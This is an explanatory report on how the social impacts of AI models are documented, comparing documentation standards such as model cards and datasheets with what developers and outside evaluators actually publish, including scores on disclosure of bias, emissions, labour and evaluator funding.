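# What AI developers and outside evaluators publish about the social impacts of models, compared with what documentation standards ask for

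## What documentation standards ask developers to report

AI documentation is the written account that a developer publishes alongside a dataset or model, covering what it is for, what went into it, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. Since 2018, researchers and companies have proposed several standard forms for it, including datasheets, model cards and factsheets. Most of the questions on these forms are technical, but some concern social impact, meaning effects on people, society and the environment. These include how well a model works for speakers of different languages, how much energy its training took and how much the people who labelled its data earned.

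Much of the recent debate is about foundation models, such as those behind chatbots. These are general-purpose generative models released without one fixed application. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes models tuned to follow instructions in general but excludes those tuned for a particular use.

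A first-party report is anything a developer publishes about its own model, while a third-party evaluation is one published by somebody else. Developers often release several documents at launch, such as a technical paper, a model card and a blog post. Reuel and colleagues treat these as a single release report, so a bias test counts whether it appears in the paper or on the card. A social impact evaluation is a structured test or measurement of a model's effects, using criteria the evaluator sets beforehand. Reuel and colleagues compare it to a standardised exam, whereas an open-ended assessment would be more like an essay.

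### Why readers rely on published results

Few buyers run their own tests. Evaluating a large model takes substantial resources, whereas reading a published result takes no computing time, as Reuel and colleagues point out. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) observed in *FactSheets*, a proposal from IBM, that many businesses also lack the expertise to compare AI services. They hoped that standard forms would prevent what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and sellers of the good ones get no reward for quality.

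Regulators also use evaluations. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for instance, makes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) one means of identifying models that pose systemic risk. Some facts, such as what data labellers earned, can't be learned by testing the finished model, so readers depend on the developer to report them.

### The main forms

The oldest of the forms is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), modeled on the sheets of operating characteristics and test results that come with electronic components. Its questions follow a dataset from the reasons for making it through to its maintenance. Dataset creators state whether the data could identify individuals, whether it reveals matters such as religion or health, and whether any of it might be "offensive, insulting, threatening". They also report whether people consented to the collection, whether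 they can withdraw that consent later, and how much crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for a fee) were paid. The January 2020 version has a further question, "What was the resource cost of collecting the data?", which covers computing, money, energy and carbon. A question on future uses gives stereotyping as an example of a possible harm.

Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions after trials in two large US technology companies. Product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other stages. After comments from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly about compliance with regulations with questions about relevant facts. Datasheets describe datasets rather than the behavior of models trained on them. For example, a datasheet can show that a dataset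 contains little Swahili, but not how a model trained on it answers in Swahili.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a structured document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. The paper's version is one to two pages long and has nine sections: Model Details, Intended Use, Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations.

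The Quantitative Analyses section is the most demanding on social impact. It asks developers to report "unitary results" for each group separately, such as women and men, and "intersectional results" for combinations, such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for intersectional results with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women in its secretarial jobs were all white, and the Black people in its factory jobs were all men. The paper's worked example is a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

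Most other social impacts come under Ethical Considerations, where the developer states whether the model uses sensitive data and describes "Risks and harms". The card has no field for energy, money or labour. It uses the word "environment" for lighting and humidity, which affect face detectors. Mitchell and colleagues refer readers to the dataset's documentation for information on annotators' pay. The card's age helps explain these omissions, since both of its examples, a smile detector and a program that scores toxic comments, are single-purpose classifiers, unlike today's foundation models. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and recommend outside audits alongside it.

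Factsheets cover a finished AI service, which may combine several models. Arnold and colleagues borrowed the format from industries in which a supplier declares in writing that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. The items fall under statement of purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and model versions). Suppliers answer "Was the dataset checked for bias?" and describe any differences in error rates between groups. Other items cover consent, the option to withdraw data, and how long the supplier keeps records of use. Suppliers also answer "was this service tested by any third party?", a question that has no counterpart on a model card.

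A supplier can complete a factsheet and reveal little, since "proprietary" is a valid answer. The paper includes a sample factsheet for an invented fingerprint-checking company. For fairness, the company says it tested its own employees and other office workers in the building and noticed no systematic differences. A few items earlier, it says the service works less well for manual labourers and children, but the office test probably included few people from either group. Energy, cost and labour come up only if the supplier attaches a datasheet.

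The term system card is looser. Procope and colleagues used it in 2022 for a document that explains how a complex system works by describing its architecture. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, now use it for a long document, published when a model is released, that covers the model and the safeguards around it. These documents have no common list of fields, and Reuel and colleagues note that they differ most in which evaluations they report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption of both model cards and system cards is uneven.

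Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, implements the model card as a file stored with the model. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* has fields for known or foreseeable problems (`bias_risks_limitations`) and for advice on dealing with them (`bias_recommendations`). The template defines a bias as "a stereotype or disproportionate performance (skew) for some subpopulations". It also has space to report the environmental impact of training.

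Model cards also have a field for carbon emissions. Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* explains how to enter a figure in grams under `co2_eq_emissions` and warns that the figure is not exact, since data centres also use energy for heating and cooling. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the details that go with the figure: where the training took place, on what hardware, and whether it was the initial training or later fine-tuning. Visitors to Hugging Face can filter for models whose cards report carbon emissions, which gives developers at least a small reason to fill in the field.

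### Seven categories of impact

These forms start with a dataset, model or service and then consider its effects, whereas *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) starts with the effects. It lists seven categories of social impact for a model and its components. The list came from two workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. The experts sorted the impacts in the first workshop and discussed how to measure them in the second.

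Bias and stereotypes are harmful associations in a model's outputs. To test for them, an evaluator can have an image model draw people in many occupations and count who appears in which job. Sensitive content includes hate, violence and sexual material, along with cultural values more broadly. A common test is to run a model's outputs through an automatic toxicity scorer, but these scorers flag harmless mentions of some identity groups and miss coded insults.

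Unequal performance means that a model works less well for some groups or languages than for others. Evaluators measure it by giving a model the same tasks in several languages and comparing each result with the best one. People often call this bias too, and the Hugging Face definition combines the two. Solaiman and colleagues separate them, which is useful because a model could be free of stereotypes about Yoruba speakers and still answer badly in Yoruba.

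Environmental impact means the energy used to train and run a model, and the resulting emissions. Developers can estimate it during training with software such as CodeCarbon, but researchers do not agree on what a total footprint should include. One privacy test measures memorisation, which is how much of a model's training text an evaluator can get it to reproduce. Financial cost is usually estimated by multiplying hardware hours by a rental price. Users may also pay more for the same request in a language that was rare in training, because providers charge by the token (a fragment of text) and such languages tend to break into more tokens.

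The seventh category, data and moderation labour, covers the paid work of writing, labelling and filtering training data and reviewing harmful content. Evaluators assess it by comparing pay, instructions and psychological support with a published code, such as the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles, rather than by testing the model. This is difficult because workers are often several contractors away from the developer. Those in precarious jobs may also be unable to document bad conditions themselves.

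A developer can report on all seven categories before anyone uses the model. Solaiman and colleagues list five more for effects on people and society after deployment: trust and personal autonomy, inequality and violence, concentrated power, work and creativity, and the wider environment. Counting stereotypes in a model's outputs belongs with the first seven, while showing that those stereotypes feed discrimination in hiring would belong with the other five. Some subjects, such as labor, appear in both groups, with annotators' wages in the first and the model's effect on the job market in the second. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a context of use give only narrow insight, but such tests can still find faults that would be unacceptable in any context.

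### Which form covers which impact

The table shows whether each of the four forms with set questions covers the seven categories. "In part" means that a form has only a general question under which the subject might come up, or covers only one side of the subject.

| Impact category | Datasheets (January 2020) | Model cards | FactSheets | Hugging Face template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Yes, for the dataset | In part, under risks and harms | Yes | Yes |
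| Sensitive content | Yes, for the dataset | In part, under risks and harms | In part, under safety risks | In part, under risks |
| Unequal performance | In part: groups in the data, possible quality problems | Yes, by group and combination of groups | Yes | Yes, as a form of bias |
| Environmental cost | Yes, for data collection | No | No | Yes, for training |
| Privacy | Yes, for the dataset | In part: use of sensitive data | Yes: consent and records of use | In part, under risks |
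| Financial cost | Yes, for data collection | No | No | No |
| Data and moderation labour | In part: pay for data collection | No | No | No |

No single form covers all seven categories for a model. Datasheets come closest, with at least one question related to each category, but the questions are about a dataset. The question about pay leaves out the moderators who review a model's output once the model is in use. Of the other three forms, only the Hugging Face template has a place for emissions, and none has a field for money or labour.

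The forms are also voluntary. Gebru and colleagues did not want their questions to be prescriptive, and Mitchell and colleagues let developers tailor the card to the model. Arnold and colleagues proposed that disclosure start voluntarily and expected pressure from customers to make it widespread. They thought outside certification might follow for the riskiest uses. Legal duties to disclose come from statutes such as the EU AI Act.

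Whether a missing figure counts as a gap depends on the standard applied. A developer who completes every section of the 2018 model card without mentioning energy has met the card's requirements but left a gap under the 2023 list by Solaiman and colleagues. Reuel and colleagues used that list to rate how fully release reports cover each impact. They found the alternatives too detailed to apply, too general, or confined to model behaviour, and they acknowledge that no list of social impacts is widely accepted. Several of them, including Irene Solaiman, also worked on the 2023 list, so they were rating developers against a standard they had helped write, though this is no reason to distrust their counts.

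### Templates for a single evaluation

A form may require a bias test without requiring the developer to describe the method, which can determine the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small open model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording, the random settings and the kind of text, and counted stereotyped words. For all four groups, the worst rate passed 5%, a level that a typical audit might flag, when the model continued a story, but the rate stayed below 5% when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor could therefore have flagged the model by testing only stories or cleared it by testing only memos, and reported accurate results either way.

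Evaluators would use the proposed Fairness Cards to report their prompts and sampling settings, who or what scored the outputs, and how they treated refusals. The treatment of refusals matters because many auditors discard them as missing data, even though a model may refuse requests about some groups more often than others.

Other templates apply the same approach to evaluations in general. Audit Cards (Staufer et al., 2025) record the circumstances of an audit, including who the auditors were and what access they had to the model. Access affects what an audit can establish. For example, an auditor who can only send questions to a chatbot cannot check its answers against the training data. EvalCards and Eval Factsheets are also templates for describing an evaluation.

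*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine such efforts into one record. It draws 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorts them into five groups, ranging from test design to publication. One field on the card, `evaluator_relationship`, shows whether the developer, an outsider or the two together ran the test. Other fields list settings such as the prompt template and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Each score also has a path that identifies exactly what was measured. In the paper's example, the path shows that a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH", a mathematics benchmark, is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Because evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand, software completes most of the card from existing benchmark descriptions and test records.

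These templates make published results easier to check and compare, but they do not specify which impacts a developer should examine. A developer that has published nothing on wages or costs has no evaluation for such a card to describe.

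## What developers publish when they release a model

Reuel and colleagues provide the most detailed count of what developers publish. They rated the release reports of 186 foundation models against the seven impact categories. About 92% of the reports had nothing on data and moderation labour, and half had nothing on sensitive content, the category developers cover most often.

### The sample

There is no official register of foundation models, so Reuel and colleagues built their own list. They took names from five public sources, including LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and a report by the consultancy Concordia AI on AI safety in China. They then added developers that appeared in other leaderboards and technical reports. Between July and October 2025 they searched each developer's website by hand for technical reports, model cards, system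 cards, blog posts and press releases.

Sizes of a model that came out together, such as the three versions of Meta's Llama 3, count as one release. Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 count as two because each had its own launch documents. The sample includes tuned versions of a model only if the model's own developer tuned them. If a developer had updated a document since the launch, the researchers scored the latest version, which favors developers.

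The 186 releases come from 54 developers. Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic) account for a third of the releases, and 24 have only one each. In 131 cases the developer released the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that others could download and run it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample favours well-known models, and it can't show what obscure developers publish.

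The paper discloses that some of the researchers had also worked on models in the sample. There is little sign that this helped anyone's score. Hugging Face, which employs several of the researchers, scored below the overall average.

### How the scoring works

Each release report received a score from 0 to 3 for reporting detail in each category. A report scores 0 if it has nothing on the category or only a generic reference, 1 if it mentions the category vaguely, and 2 if it gives concrete results but little detail about the method. It scores 3 if it gives enough detail, including the data, design and limitations, for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

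Three invented sentences show how this works in practice:

- "We check our models for harmful stereotypes before release." This scores 1 for bias, because it mentions a check but gives no result.
- "The model chose the stereotyped answer to 12% of the questions on a public bias benchmark." This scores 2. To reach 3, the developer would also have to explain how it ran the test, who or what judged the answers, and what the figure leaves out.
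- "We trained the model for 30 days on 2,000 H100 chips." This scores 1 for environmental cost and 1 for financial cost, although it mentions neither energy nor money.

The last result follows from special rules for the two cost categories. Reuel and colleagues gave 1 point for technical details from which a reader could roughly estimate the cost, such as the type of chip and the training time. They gave 2 points for an actual figure covering a substantial part of the work, such as 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training, and 3 for a figure with its derivation. The prices developers charge customers did not count, since a company may set them well above or below its costs.

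A developer can earn a score of 1 with just a warning that the model "can exhibit" bias, without having tested anything. Stating "we did not test for bias" would have scored 0, but the researchers found no such statement in any report. As a result, a reader usually can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and kept the result private.

The scores also don't measure the quality of a test. A bias audit based on stories and one based on personnel memos could reach opposite conclusions, as in the Qwen experiment, and both score 3 if fully described. A developer who carefully documents a serious stereotyping problem also gets a 3, so a high score doesn't mean a better model. Reuel and colleagues argue that disclosure has to come first because nobody can judge a test without knowing how it worked. That seems right, but it makes their figures an upper limit on how much sound evaluation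 developers publish.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. To check their consistency, two people independently scored 20 of the releases in all seven categories, giving 140 pairs of scores. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.75 for these pairs and 0.83 for another 250 pairs from documents published after release.

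The two scores were identical in 85% of the 390 pairs and within one point in 96%. Alpha is more informative than these agreement rates, because most release scores are 0 and two annotators would often match by chance. Disagreements seem to have come more from ambiguous documents than from strict or lenient annotators. When the researchers modelled the two sources separately, the documents accounted for more of the variation in five of the seven categories. Any single score could easily be off by a point, but errors of that size should matter much less in averages over dozens of releases.

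### What is missing

The table shows Reuel and colleagues' figures for the share of release reports that scored 0 in each category. The two columns of averages are calculated from their quarterly results.

| Impact category | Reports with nothing | Average score, all reports | Average score, reports with something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and moderation labour | 91.9% | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
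| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Unequal performance | 65.1% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Environmental cost | 58.6% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Financial cost | 53.8% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Sensitive content | 50.0% | 0.91 | 1.8 |

Only 15 of the 186 reports had anything on labour, and 32 had anything on privacy. The 2018 model card has no field for labour, which may explain why so few reports addressed it. The card does ask for results by group, but nearly two thirds of the reports had nothing on unequal performance.

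The last column shows that reports fall short in different ways. Most developers publish nothing on bias, but those that do typically give actual results, and their average score is just above 2. Financial cost is one of the better-covered categories, but most reports that cover it say little. The 86 reports with something on it earned only 100 points in total, so at least 72 of them must have scored 1, the score for listing hardware or making a vague remark. At most 14 of the 186 reports, or about 8%, can have given a concrete figure for money, about the same share as mentioned labour at all.

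Reporting on environmental impact has a milder version of the same problem. The 41% of reports that gave any information on it include some that gave only chip types or training times. An expert could roughly estimate energy use from these details, but a typical buyer could not.

### Differences between developers

A few developers published much more than the rest. The table shows average scores at release for eight developers, with the number of releases in brackets.

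| Developer | Labour | Privacy | Bias | Unequal performance | Environment | Financial cost | Sensitive content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 0.67 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta (8) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| Cohere (6) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek (5) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
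| OpenAI (17) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic (9) | 0 | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| Mistral (11) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| xAI (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google has the highest overall average of the 54 developers, at 1.30, but that score is closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result. Eleven developers, including xAI, Tencent and SenseTime, scored 0 in every category for every release.

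Google and Meta had similar average scores, but Google published more on bias and privacy, while Meta published far more on environmental impact and nothing on labour. Most of Anthropic's points came from bias and sensitive content, and none of its nine release reports had anything on environmental impact or labour.

The overall figures are a poor guide to who reports well today because they average over a developer's whole history. Meta's average includes some thorough reports from 2022 and 2023 that its later releases did not match, while xAI had only three releases in the sample, all recent. The overall average also gives each category equal weight, so the emissions column is more useful to a reader who cares mainly about emissions.

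Differences between sectors are small and are based on few cases. Academic groups averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56 each, and government-affiliated developers 0.36. Of the 186 releases, 155 came from companies and only eight from academic groups. Academic groups led mostly because of higher scores on unequal performance and the environment, but they scored only half as high as companies on bias (0.38 against 0.76). US developers averaged 0.72 and Chinese developers 0.31.

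Reuel and colleagues tested whether developers who release their weights also disclose more in their documents. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others, such as sector and country, constant. Open weights roughly doubled the odds of a higher score on financial cost, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.3 times. The estimate for environmental cost was similar, at about 1.8 times, but its interval included no effect. There was no clear difference in the other five categories.

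Even this modest effect needs caution, because the regression combines developers' own reports with outside evaluations and so does not isolate what developers choose to publish. Developers who share weights may also be more likely to list their chips and training time, which earns a point in both cost categories. That would show that they are more open about technical details, but not that they are more willing to discuss costs.

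### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on bias and the environment. The yearly figures below combine the average scores they publish for each quarter.

| Period | Releases | All seven categories | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
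| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| January–September 2025 | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The overall average halved between 2022 and 2025. Reporting on the environment and bias accounted for most of the fall, while reporting on sensitive content and unequal performance changed less. The early figures are unreliable because the sample has only ten releases from before 2022, and several quarters have just one. The quarterly average was 1.64 in late 2021, based on two releases, and 0 in early 2022, based on one, so the apparent trend depends heavily on which of these quarters a comparison starts from.

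The mix of developers also changed. If two developers average 1.0 and are joined by two newcomers who publish nothing, the average falls to 0.5 although nobody has cut back. Something like this happened, since many developers in the later quarters were new to the field. xAI, for example, did not exist before 2023. The fall matters to a reader choosing among all the models on the market, whatever its cause, but it does not show that any particular developer became less open.

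Comparing releases from the same developer avoids this problem. Reuel and colleagues note that Meta's reports on OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, published between May 2022 and July 2023, were strong on bias. Each scored 3 on bias, sensitive content and the environment. Llama 4, from April 2025, scored only 1 on both bias and sensitive content. Meta's total across the seven categories fell from 10 to 6 out of a possible 21.

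Meta also changed what it meant by bias. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes a note from the Llama 4 launch in which Meta wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on political and social topics. Political lean is reasonable to test, but a model without it could still produce stereotypes about women or Muslims, such as the assumption that nurses are female.

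Google's scores also trend downwards. PaLM 2, from May 2023, earned 17 of the 21 points, with a 3 in every category except the two for costs. It was one of the few releases with a detailed account of labour. Gemini 2.5, from 2025, earned 5 points, 3 of them for privacy. Google's early reports were uneven, though. Flan-UL2, from May 2022, earned only 2 points, so the trend here also depends on the starting point. Reuel and colleagues see a similar decline at Anthropic.

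The figures for environmental reporting fit two separate drops, at the start of 2023 and the start of 2025, better than a single one in late 2023. The average fell from 1.43 in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.75 in the first quarter of 2023, stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 for two years, and then fell to about 0.2 in 2025. Reuel and colleagues date the decline to the period after the third quarter of 2023. The average was lower in that period, at 0.48 compared with 1.07 before, but most of the drop had already happened by then.

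Meta was an exception to this decline, as its environmental score for Llama 4 was still 3. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, lists 7.38 million hours of computing on chips that draw up to 700 watts each, and emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Readers can check the emissions figure because the hours and wattage come to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. Meta must therefore have assumed around 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which readers can compare with published data for the local grid.

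The same card also gives the emissions as zero. The first figure is "location-based", which uses the average emissions of the grid where the training took place. The zero is "market-based", which accounts for the clean electricity that a company buys under contract. Both methods are standard, but a developer that published only the zero would give readers a very different impression.

Anthropic's and Mistral's environmental scores could not fall, because they were 0 for every release. Google's score fell from 3 for its GLaM model in 2021 to 0 for Gemini 2.5. The fall in the average therefore seems to come partly from some developers reporting less and partly from the arrival of others that had never reported emissions. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) also finds that transparency about AI's environmental impact has decreased, and that people have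 turned to rough estimates instead, which then circulate without their original context.

Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025. The overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, its highest level since early 2024. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and privacy from 0 to 0.64. Environmental reporting fell slightly, to 0.18. Only 11 releases came out that quarter, so three or four thorough reports could account for most of the rise. Data collection ended in October 2025, so the study can't show whether the recovery lasted.

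The evidence that Meta and Google now publish less on bias than they did in 2023 is fairly strong, because it does not depend on which other developers entered the market. The evidence for a general decline in reporting is weaker. The average release reports less, but reporting has not declined in every category or for every developer.

### Reports that arrive late

Developers sometimes publish an evaluation months or years after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 with little publicity and no accompanying report, then published fairness results a year and a half later. Google and Mistral published environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large about 6 to 18 months after release. This is why Mistral has an environmental score of 0 in the table above even though it later published figures.

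According to Reuel and colleagues, 13% of the first-party entries in their dataset came after release (191 entries, compared with 1,302 at release). That percentage understates the role of late reports. The 1,302 entries include one for each of seven categories in each of 186 releases, and 873 of them are zeros, which leaves 429 that contain anything. If the late entries all contain something, they make up about three in ten of the social impact results that developers published.

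Late reports also tend to be more detailed. The paper's average score for all first-party entries is 0.77, well below the average for outside evaluators, while release reports alone average about 0.56. If late reports explain the difference between 0.56 and 0.77, they must average around 2, the score for concrete results. But they added little to the categories with the least reporting. Only three late entries concerned financial cost and none concerned labour, while sensitive content had the most.

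A late report is still useful to researchers and to people using the model. But it comes too late for a company that has already built a product on the model, or for a hospital or school that has signed a contract. Switching models at that point may mean rewriting software and repeating tests. Late results are also harder to find, because they often appear in a separate paper or blog post. Someone who reads only the launch documents for GPT-3.5 would not know that OpenAI later published fairness results. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard reports that developers keep updating, so readers could find early and late results in one place.

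## What outside evaluators cover, and who pays them

Outside evaluators publish far more than developers do on sensitive content, bias and unequal performance, but they don't cover everything that developers omit. Besides the 186 release reports, Reuel and colleagues collected 248 sources published after the models came out, including academic papers and leaderboards. These sources contain 1,388 third-party entries on sensitive content and none on data and moderation labour.

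### How the search worked

The researchers looked for papers with Paperfinder, a literature search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Their queries began "evaluating foundation models on" and ended with keywords for each category, such as "stereotype" for bias and "carbon" for environmental cost. They kept only peer-reviewed papers and added some that team members suggested. They also searched Google and Hugging Face for leaderboards.

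Outsiders wrote 211 of the 248 sources, and 17 are developers' late reports on their own models. In the remaining 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models. Reuel and colleagues count the results for the other companies' models as third-party evaluations, although a developer has an interest in how its rivals score.

Each entry covers one version of a model, in one category, from one source, so a study that measures toxicity in 12 models adds 12 entries. The dataset has 2,719 third-party entries from 231 sources, or nearly 12 per source. A few large comparisons can therefore make a category look better studied than it is.

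The search also favours subjects that academics write papers about. A newspaper investigation into data labellers' pay would not have passed the peer-review filter. The keywords were in English, so studies in other languages were less likely to turn up. The zero for labour means the search found no evaluation of the labour behind a particular model, but journalists and campaigners may still have investigated it.

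### Which subjects and models get attention

Outsiders can test for sensitive content, bias (465 entries) and unequal performance (386) just by sending prompts to a model and scoring the answers. These three categories make up 82% of third-party entries. Financial cost (164), privacy (162) and environmental impact (154) have far fewer entries. An outsider can download an open model and measure the electricity it uses to answer questions, but usually needs information from the developer to work out how much training used.

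Models from US developers have the most outside evaluations, followed by Chinese models. Google, Alibaba and Anthropic account for 642 entries, nearly a quarter of the total. The Chinese companies Baidu and iFLYTEK have three entries each, and EuroLLM, a model from a European consortium, has one. iFLYTEK's release reports had nothing in any category, so a buyer considering its models would find very little from the company or from outside evaluators.

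Reuel and colleagues think popularity explains most of this pattern, although they note that reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get. Their sample also favours well-known models. But commercial success isn't the only thing that attracts evaluators. BigScience, an academic developer, has 76 entries for three releases, more than DeepSeek's 66 for five.

Third-party coverage has gaps even for popular developers. Anthropic has 184 third-party entries, but none concern environmental cost, which its release reports also left out. DeepSeek has no third-party entries on environmental cost either.

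### Are outside evaluations more detailed?

Reuel and colleagues report an average detail score of 0.77 for first-party entries and 2.64 for third-party entries, on the scale from 0 to 3. The gap remained large in the regression they also used to study open weights. When developers reported on their own models, the odds of a higher score were about 100 times lower for unequal performance and about nine times lower for financial cost.

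Much of this gap comes from how the two kinds of report entered the sample. A release report scores 0 in every category it doesn't mention, whereas an outside study is in the sample only because it evaluated something. If a developer publishes a thorough bias test and nothing else on social impact, its release report gets one 3 and six 0s, for an average of 0.43, while a university that publishes the same test averages 3. The regression doesn't correct for this, because it includes the developers' zeros.

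A fairer comparison leaves out reports that don't mention the subject being scored. Only 61 of the 186 reports mention bias, so leaving out the rest raises the developers' average on it from 0.7 to 2.1. The table shows both averages next to an estimate for outside evaluations.

| Impact category | Release reports, all | Release reports with something | Third-party entries (estimated) | Share of the gap due to silence |
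|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | About two thirds |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | About 60% |
| Unequal performance | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | About 60% |
| Sensitive content | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | About half |
| Environmental cost | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | About half |
| Financial cost | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | All |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.1 | 1.5 | No entries | – |

Reuel and colleagues don't publish third-party averages for each category, so the ones in the table are estimates, made by subtracting developers' scores from the totals for the whole dataset and assuming that developers' late reports averaged about 2.

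The gap between outside evaluators and developers on bias is about 2.2 points. Of that, 1.4 points come from developers who report nothing on bias, and the other 0.8 from developers whose published results usually give less information about the method than outside studies do. Outside evaluators report financial cost in no more detail than the developers who mention it.

Some of the remaining gap may also come from peer review, since reviewers often ask for more detail on methods. A paper on stereotypes can also devote all its pages to that one subject. A large study can also count many times, because a well-documented paper on 30 models can add thirty scores of 3 to the average. These factors make 2.64 a poor guide to what a typical outside evaluator would produce. Developers should still describe their methods, because readers need them wherever a result appears.

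According to the paper's main text, developers report less than third parties in all seven categories, but the regression can't support this for labour. The estimate for labour is close to zero, with an interval that runs from a large negative effect to a large positive one. A robustness check gives a 98% probability that the effect is negative, but this must come from the model's assumptions, because the data contain no third-party entries on labour to compare with the developers' entries.

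### Who pays for outside evaluations

Some outside evaluators test models before release, when they need the developer's permission to use them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

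The same few outside evaluators appear on different developers' cards, and sometimes a developer helps fund an organisation that evaluates its models. The evaluators' other funding comes mainly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. The study found this funding more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study may miss some payments because it covers only relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts evaluations of every kind, so the share done by developers themselves could be different for social impact evaluations alone.

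Epoch AI's tests help the public compare models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and both companies also pay it. Its *Support us* page lists paid work for OpenAI to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and for Google DeepMind to evaluate models. These payments don't show that any result was wrong, and readers can take them into account because Epoch AI discloses them. The page may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

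Relying on clients for income can make an evaluator reluctant to publish bad news. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* compares this risk to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, a valuable client. It describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the evaluations that governments and the public want, and proposes pooling money instead.

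*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out a detailed version of this idea. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward a favourable result. This would remove one source of pressure on evaluators, but someone would still have to decide which subjects they examine.

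Other proposals concern the evaluators' own conduct. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

### What invited evaluators test for

More money for invited evaluators wouldn't necessarily produce more evidence on social impact. The best-known invited evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which work with developers to look for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Reuel and colleagues looked for reports these organisations had produced with developers, but left them out of the dataset because the reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

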